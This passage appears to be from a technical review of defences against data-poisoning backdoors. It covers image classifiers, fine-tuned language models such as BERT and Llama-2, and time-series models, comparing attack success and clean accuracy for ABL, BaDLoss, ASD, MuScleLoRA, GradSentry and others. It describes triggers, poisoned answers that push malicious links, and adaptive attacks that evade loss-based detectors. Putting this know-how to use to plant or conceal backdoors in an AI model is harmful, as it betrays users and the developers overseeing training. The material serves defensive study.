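| Data set | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, BaDLoss | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, BaDLoss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.2% | 4.0% | 91.9% | 85.1% |
| Traffic signs | 74.4% | 32.7% | 97.6% | 94.7% |
| Imagenette | 74.0% | 13.1% | 91.0% | 86.2% |

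On CIFAR-10, six of the seven attacks succeeded at most 3.1% of the time. The exception was SIG, which succeeded 19.9% of the time, compared with 18.9% without a defence. SIG leaves labels correct, so its samples may follow nearly the same trajectories as ordinary pictures of the class. Some of its remaining success might not come from a backdoor, because the team tested SIG with stripes twice as strong as those in the training pictures, and these could confuse even a clean model.

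On traffic signs, BaDLoss did worse against single attacks than against all of them together. Random blend alone succeeded 67.3% of the time and SIG alone 60.7%, while the average success rate in the combined test was 10.3%. The team does not explain why additional attacks made the defence more effective.

### The cost of discarding 40% of the data

Although only about 8% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned in the test with all attacks present, BaDLoss had to discard far more to stop them.

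| Share discarded | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, traffic signs | Clean accuracy, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.2% | 91.3% | 48.2% | 96.8% |
| 20% | 60.2% | 91.0% | 35.9% | 97.6% |
| 30% | 33.3% | 89.9% | 24.5% | 96.1% |
| 40% | 11.4% | 88.4% | 10.5% | 94.8% |
| 50% | 6.4% | 85.8% | 5.0% | 91.5% |

Discarding 10% of CIFAR-10 had almost no effect on the attacks, so many clean samples must be farther from the verified trajectories than most of the poison. The attacks failed in the order their loss curves suggest. The single-pixel attack, whose loss was always too high, failed once BaDLoss discarded 20% of the data. The patch attack, whose loss stayed close to that of clean samples, still succeeded 41% of the time when 30% was discarded and failed only at 40%.

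On traffic signs, BaDLoss discarded 95.1% of the poisoned samples when set to discard 40% of the training data. Poison made up about 10% of the data, which implies a false alarm rate of about 34% and a precision of about 24%.

The data that BaDLoss discards matter more than the data lost in some other defences. BaDLoss removes unusual pictures, which probably include many of the hard, clean samples most useful for training, whereas anti-backdoor coreset selection removes mainly easy ones. In the single-attack tests on CIFAR-10, where there was less poison to remove, clean accuracy fell by almost seven percentage points.

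BaDLoss discards a larger share of clean pictures from small classes. It discarded 25.5% of the clean pictures in the largest traffic-sign classes, which average about 1,300 pictures each, and 52.5% in the smallest, which have about 140. If the defender draws the 250 verified samples at random from a set of 39,000 pictures, a class of 140 supplies about one of them. The team suggests including a minimum number from each class, but did not test this.

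BaDLoss did work at a much lower poison rate on the full ImageNet set. Five attacks together poisoned 0.28% of the pictures, and BaDLoss cut their average success rate from 88.6% to 15.6%, although SIG still succeeded 46% of the time. Clean accuracy fell from 58.0% to 54.5%. Discarding 40% of the pictures removes around 480,000, of which at most 3,400 are poisoned.

### Can an attacker slow the fitting on purpose?

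An attacker who knows that a defence watches the loss may try to keep the loss on poisoned samples from looking suspicious. Li and colleagues acknowledged that an attack might get around ABL's threshold by keeping this loss high, but they considered it unclear how an attacker could do so without interfering with the training itself. They left the question for future work.

Later experiments partly answer it. Cover samples, for example, slow the fitting even when the attacker has no control over the training. The ASD paper tested a trigger designed to make the loss fall similarly for poisoned and clean samples. At three of four trigger strengths, this attack succeeded more than 99% of the time against ABL. In two of these cases, ABL's clean accuracy was only 72% and 75%, which suggests that it unlearned clean pictures and left the backdoor in place. DBD failed at the highest strength, while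 ASD kept attack success at about 1% at all four strengths.

BaDLoss also flags samples that the model learns slowly, so to evade it an attacker would have to make the poisoned samples follow the loss trajectories of clean samples over many epochs. The BaDLoss team acknowledges that such an attack could work but did not test one. It argues that the attack would need several training runs, and therefore too much computation to be practical. That argument is more convincing for ImageNet than for CIFAR-10, where a training run can take about half an hour.

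### Tests by the defenders

The inventors of DBD, ASD and TR each designed attacks against their own defence. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* reports the results for DBD, and Zhu and colleagues report those for TR, which traps the backdoor in a removable side branch. All the tests used CIFAR-10.

| Defence | What the attack tried to influence | Attack success without the defence | Attack success with the defence |
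|---|---|---|---|
| DBD | Grouping of poisoned samples in label-free features | 99.70% | 1.02% |
| ASD | Fall in loss | 99.8% | 1.4% |
| ASD | Similarity to the target class | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| TR | Speed of fitting | 99.99% | 0% |
| TR | Learning in the side branch | 99.84% | 0.01% |
| TR | Similarity of poisoned and clean features | 80.84% | 1.90% |

The simulated attackers could use the entire clean data set and knew the architecture of the defender's network. In the DBD test, the trigger could also cover the whole picture and did not have to be hard to see. If an attack fails despite these advantages, that is some evidence for the defence.

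However, the DBD result is weak evidence about fitting speed, because that attack was designed for a different purpose. Slower fitting of mislabelled samples would probably help DBD anyway, because it treats samples with a low loss as trustworthy.

All three teams give a similar explanation for the failures. The attacker optimises the trigger on one trained network, and the trigger loses its special properties when the defender trains another network from a new random start. For DBD and ASD, the trigger can only have lost the property meant to fool the defence, because undefended models still learned the backdoor almost perfectly while reaching normal clean accuracy of about 95%.

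The TR figures are harder to interpret because the success rates without the defence appear to come from the model that the attacker used to optimise the trigger. In the two tests with an 18-layer network, that model had a clean accuracy of 88.2% and 81.0%, compared with about 94.5% for undefended models elsewhere in the paper. If the triggers do not work on newly trained models, the attacks would fail even without TR. Zhu and colleagues do not report a control for this, which would require training a new, undefended model on the same poisoned data. They observed that the side branch still learned the poisoned samples first in the second test, which suggests that at least that trigger remained learnable.

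A failed attack also shows only that one method did not work. Designers know their defence well enough to find its weak points, but they have little reason to keep improving an attack until it succeeds. DBD had resisted the attack its own inventors built for it, but in the ASD experiments it failed almost completely against the strongest version of an attack built for ASD.

Tests by a defence's own inventors can still reveal a weakness, as the one using a trigger optimised against PGRL did. In a more demanding test of the other defences, an independent team would revise its attack after each failure and compare every result with that of an undefended model trained from scratch on the same data.

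## Pretrained models, text and time series

Most of the models in the experiments so far started from random weights, so they had to learn the trigger and the ordinary task at the same time. Developers now often take a pretrained model, which has already learned general features from a large data set, and fine-tune it on a smaller set for one task. If an attacker poisons the smaller set, the model can already distinguish a truck from a bird, or praise from complaint, before it sees a poisoned sample. It may then no longer learn the trigger faster than the ordinary task.

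### Language models that learn the task first

Zhu, Qin and colleagues found that language models learn the ordinary task before the trigger during fine-tuning (*Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, 2022). They fine-tuned RoBERTa on three labelled datasets covering movie reviews, news topics and hate speech. One attack inserted meaningless words such as "cf" or "mn" and changed the label. Another rewrote each sentence into a fixed grammatical structure.

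In measurements taken at regular intervals during training on the movie reviews with the inserted words, clean accuracy rose first and attack success followed, until both were high. Maps of the model's features matched this order. Early in training, negative reviews with a trigger word lay among the other negative reviews, but later they formed four separate clusters, one for each trigger word.

The same order appeared without any trigger. Zhu, Qin and colleagues mixed 6,920 movie reviews with 464 news items and trained one model on both tasks. Cutting training from ten epochs to one lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on the reviews and by 8.9 points on the news. A model can therefore learn something late simply because it is rare in the data.

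Pretraining presumably strengthens the class features, but the small number of classes may also contribute to the delay. In the linear example used earlier to explain fast fitting, the trigger has less of an advantage when there are fewer classes, and movie reviews have only two, positive and negative. At a poison rate of 10%, the trigger would have to be 2.2 times as strong as the class feature for the model to learn both equally fast.

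These measurements were made on test inputs and don't include the loss on individual training samples. If the training loss follows the same order, ABL would isolate clean samples, and a rule that trusts samples with a low loss would work better.

### Stopping before the model learns the trigger

Zhu, Qin and colleagues propose restricting training so that the model learns the task but not the trigger. This doesn't require identifying any poisoned samples. They tried training for fewer epochs, lowering the learning rate and limiting how much the model could change.

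To limit capacity, they started from methods such as LoRA, which leave the pretrained weights fixed and train a small set of added weights. They generated all the added weights from a short list of numbers, called the bottleneck. On the movie reviews, with one of these methods, shrinking the bottleneck from 32 numbers to 4 cut the word attack's success rate from 97.2% to 8.1%, while clean accuracy fell only from 94.5% to 93.7%.

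The bottleneck may work mainly by slowing training, in which case all three restrictions do much the same thing. It reduces how far a training step moves the weights. But even a bottleneck of one number does not rule out any particular final weights, because the layer that expands the short list into the full set of weights is also trainable.

They worked less well against other triggers. The table gives attack success rates on movie reviews for a fixed added sentence and for text rewritten in the style of the Bible.

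| Training | Added sentence | Bible style |
|---|---|---|
| Ten epochs, ordinary learning rate | 100% | 86.2% |
| Bottleneck of one number | 42.2% | 60.9% |
| One epoch | 35.2% | 61.8% |
| Ten epochs, learning rate cut to a fortieth | 60.8% | 42.2% |

None of the restrictions was best against both attacks. When Zhu, Qin and colleagues compared their approach with four older defences, they used the bottleneck result for the added-sentence attack and the learning-rate result for the style attack. A defender who doesn't know which attack was used could not choose between them this way. Some of the remaining attack success may also be ordinary error, because rewriting a review can obscure its meaning.

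On news topics, fewer epochs or a lower learning rate hardly weakened the grammatical trigger. The defence was also weaker when there was more poison. With a bottleneck of one number, the grammatical attack on movie reviews succeeded 42.1% of the time at a poison rate of 10% and 65.9% at 20%. ABL's ranking, by contrast, tends to improve as the poison rate rises.

### When the backdoor converges faster

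In *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on movie reviews poisoned with trigger words or a trigger sentence. They reported that the backdoor converged faster than the clean task.

One study treated the model as a function from text to scores and split it into low-frequency and high-frequency parts. The low-frequency part changes gradually as the text changes, and the high-frequency part changes abruptly. Neural networks tend to fit low frequencies first. The backdoor consisted almost entirely of low frequencies, and its high-frequency share was typically about a hundredth of the clean task's.

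For each part, they measured how far the model was from the correct output:

relative error = ‖model's output − correct output‖ / ‖correct output‖.

The low-frequency error on the backdoor fluctuated at first and then dropped steeply, while the error on the clean task fell gradually. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a model can start learning the trigger later and still learn it in fewer steps. A defence that looks for a steep fall in loss could therefore work where one that ranks samples by early loss fails. Neither team tested such defences on these models.

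Wu, Zhang and colleagues also found that limiting capacity is not enough. Their own defence, MuScleLoRA, adds two measures to LoRA. It rescales some of the signals inside the added weights so that the clean task becomes easier to learn, and it steers each update with a few dozen verified samples. If g is the gradient from the suspect data and c is the gradient from the verified samples, the steered gradient is

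(|g · c| / ‖c‖²) × c.

The result always points in the direction of c, so early updates follow the verified samples. MuScleLoRA gradually mixes g back in because the model cannot learn the whole task from a few dozen samples.

The table gives attack success rates on movie reviews at a poison rate of 10%, for BERT and for the much larger Llama-2-7B.

| Attack | BERT, no defence | BERT, LoRA | BERT, MuScleLoRA | Llama, no defence | Llama, LoRA | Llama, MuScleLoRA |
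|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 94.6% | 65.6% | 12.9% | 98.1% | 16.6% | 10.6% |
| Added sentence | 99.9% | 96.2% | 19.0% | 100% | 93.5% | 13.9% |
| Grammatical structure | 93.5% | 53.0% | 25.1% | 96.1% | 78.1% | 26.9% |
| Style | 77.2% | 57.2% | 33.2% | 98.6% | 93.9% | 39.0% |

If the LoRA columns use ordinary LoRA, they are a weak test of moderate fitting, because Zhu, Qin and colleagues had already found ordinary LoRA insufficient without the shared bottleneck. MuScleLoRA lowered BERT's clean accuracy by about three to five points. Without the verified samples, the added-sentence attack still succeeded 75.2% of the time on BERT, so much of the protection comes from those samples.

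### Pretrained image models

Zhu, Qin and colleagues also fine-tuned VGG16, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, on poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures. With a patch trigger and a low learning rate, the model mostly learned the ordinary task during the first few epochs, while attack success stayed low. Li and colleagues found the reverse when they developed ABL. The two experiments differ in both pretraining and learning rate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pretraining.

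The result did not hold for a pattern blended over the whole picture. Neither training for fewer epochs nor lowering the learning rate stopped that attack, even though the model was pretrained. A pretrained network may already have features that respond to such a pattern, in which case training only has to connect them to the target label.

Feature maps from Zhu and colleagues, who developed the removable side branch TR, support this possibility for patches too. In an 18-layer network pretrained on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 pictures with the BadNets patch lay in a sparse, fairly isolated region, whereas in a randomly initialised network they were mixed with clean pictures. Zhu and colleagues conclude that poison is easier to separate during fine-tuning than during training from scratch, and that defences designed for fine-tuned language models may therefore fail on image models trained from scratch.

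Their maps do not show which samples a model fits first. A detector can easily find an isolated group, but a classifier can also easily link that group to the target label. Pretraining could therefore help a network learn both the task and the trigger faster, and which one it learns first would depend on the features it already has.

### Filtering by gradient before fine-tuning

Large language models usually generate text instead of choosing a class, so an attack need not have a target label. In the tests in *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), each poisoned sample paired a question containing a trigger with an answer that ended with an invitation to click on a malicious link. GradSentry examines each sample's gradient before fine-tuning begins, so it does not depend on the order in which the model learns the samples.

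For each sample, GradSentry computes the gradient for the model's last layer, which turns internal features into scores for possible next words. This gradient is a large matrix. A standard decomposition splits it into separate directions and gives the strength of each, called a singular value. GradSentry keeps the 16 largest, divides them by their sum to get shares p(j), and computes

spectral entropy = −Σ p(j) ln p(j) / ln 16.

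The score is near 0 if one direction dominates and near 1 if all are equally strong. In a smaller example with four directions, where the divisor is ln 4, shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a score of 0.12, and shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.92. GradSentry flags samples with high scores and places the threshold in the gap between the two groups. If it finds no clear gap, it uses a threshold of 0.7.

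Zhao, Xu and colleagues argue that a clean sample mostly reinforces directions the model already uses, while a poisoned one has to teach both the answer and the response to the trigger. Answer length offers another explanation. The gradient is a sum with one term per word or word fragment,

gradient = Σ (predicted probabilities − correct word) × (internal features),

and each term has only one direction. If training counts only the words of the answer, a one-word answer gives a score near 0, and adding a long malicious phrase raises it. All the main tests used the same phrase, so they cannot separate the two explanations. An attack with a short malicious answer, or clean data with long answers, would be a harder test.

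GradSentry found every poisoned sample in tests on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering sets, four attacks and a poison rate of 10%. It reduced attack success rates, which had ranged from 50% to 99.5%, to zero. Precision, calculated from the published scores, was about 95% or higher on three sets but only 54% to 58% on the fourth, WebQA. GradSentry also found every poisoned sample at poison rates from 1% to 90%. On clean data, it kept 97.2% of the samples on average and 89.4% on WebQA.

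Two other filters, CUBE and GraCeFul, look for clusters of samples and stopped the attacks almost as completely as GradSentry. GradSentry does better mainly at extreme poison rates, on small data sets and on clean data, where CUBE and GraCeFul kept only 73.4% and 79.4% of the samples. The comparison includes no filter based on training loss, so it doesn't show whether gradients work better than fitting speed for finding poison in these models' training data.

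### Classifying time series

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as a heartbeat recording. *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tests ABL on three sets of labelled series (spoken digits, heartbeats and hand gestures) and proposes a successor, E2ABL. Two of ABL's inventors worked on the paper.

E2ABL attaches a second classifier to the early layers of the network. This classifier trains on all the data for two epochs, and the training program then ranks samples by how far and how soon their loss fell:

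weighted fall = Σ (loss in epoch i − 1 − loss in epoch i) / (i − 1)², for i = 2, 3, ….

A sample with losses of 2.3, 0.3 and 0.1 scores 2.05, while one with losses of 2.3, 2.1 and 0.1 scores 0.70, although the loss falls by 2.2 in total for both. The rule therefore depends heavily on the trigger being learned early.

The second classifier trains on the 20% of samples with the largest falls, and the main one trains on the other 80%. E2ABL takes the target label to be the one that the second classifier predicts most often for the top 1%. It relabels those samples with the main classifier's most likely other label and adds them to the main classifier's training data. It repeats the split after every epoch and discards the second classifier at the end.

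The table shows averages over three attacks at a poison rate of 10%.

| Data set | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, ABL | Attack success, E2ABL | Clean accuracy, ABL | Clean accuracy, E2ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 92.4% | 9.4% | 6.5% | 81.5% | 82.9% |
| Heartbeats | 91.0% | 4.2% | 3.1% | 92.4% | 95.7% |
| Gestures | 92.6% | 6.3% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 90.7% |

ABL already worked well, which suggests that models fit poisoned samples quickly when classifying time series, as they do with images, at least at this high poison rate. The hardest attack for both defences generates a different trigger for each series. On spoken digits, it still succeeded 24.1% of the time against ABL and 16.9% against E2ABL.

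### Forecasting instead of classifying

ABL failed when the model had to predict future values. *TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 defences on forecasting models, including ABL and ESTI, another defence based on training loss. The models predicted the next 12 steps of many parallel series, called channels, from the previous 12. The attacker inserted a trigger into 30% of the channels at 3% of the time steps and replaced the values that followed with a chosen pattern.

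With no classes, there is no attack success rate. Nguyen, Liang and colleagues instead measured the average error on clean inputs and the distance between triggered forecasts and the attacker's pattern. A defence should keep the clean error low and the distance high. Since a defence that ruins all forecasts also increases the distance, they combined the two measures:

gain = 1 − (distance without defence / distance with defence)

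cost = 1 − (clean error without defence / clean error with defence)

rating = (1 + gain − cost) / 2,

with negative gains and costs counted as zero. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, and one that doubles the distance at no cost scores 0.75. The rating does not show whether a triggered forecast is correct, because it can be far from the attacker's pattern and still be wrong.

The next table gives results on traffic data, averaged over three forecasting models. One attack uses a fixed random trigger, and the other, BackTime, generates a trigger for each input.

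| Defence | Clean error, random trigger | Distance, random trigger | Rating, random trigger | Rating, BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 17.8 | – | – |
| ABL | 19.6 | 19.1 | 0.493 | 0.509 |
| ESTI | 19.9 | 17.2 | 0.454 | 0.532 |
| PDB (needs clean data) | 18.6 | 54.7 | 0.693 | 0.639 |
| TimeGuard | 17.9 | 104.7 | 0.868 | 0.808 |

ABL and ESTI averaged 0.497, slightly worse than no defence. In one forecasting model trained on weather data, the losses on poisoned and clean samples became nearly equal within the first few epochs, so ranking samples by loss could do little to tell them apart.

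Nguyen, Liang and colleagues suggest two reasons. A forecast is a set of continuous values, so a poisoned sample has no wrong class label to distinguish it. The training samples also overlap. Each covers 24 consecutive steps, so one altered value appears in up to 24 samples. If attacks begin at 3% of the steps, chosen at random, about 52% of the samples contain the start of at least one attack. Many supposedly clean samples are therefore partly poisoned and hard to predict.

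Most channels in a poisoned sample are clean, which weakens any signal averaged over the whole sample. Nguyen, Liang and colleagues' defence, TimeGuard, therefore judges each channel separately at each point in time. It starts with a small pool of channel segments that look reliable and gradually adds more. It still uses the loss to choose them, but combines it with a distance measure intended to keep out segments closely related to poisoned ones. TimeGuard needs no verified clean data, and its error on clean inputs stayed within 5% of the undefended models' error.
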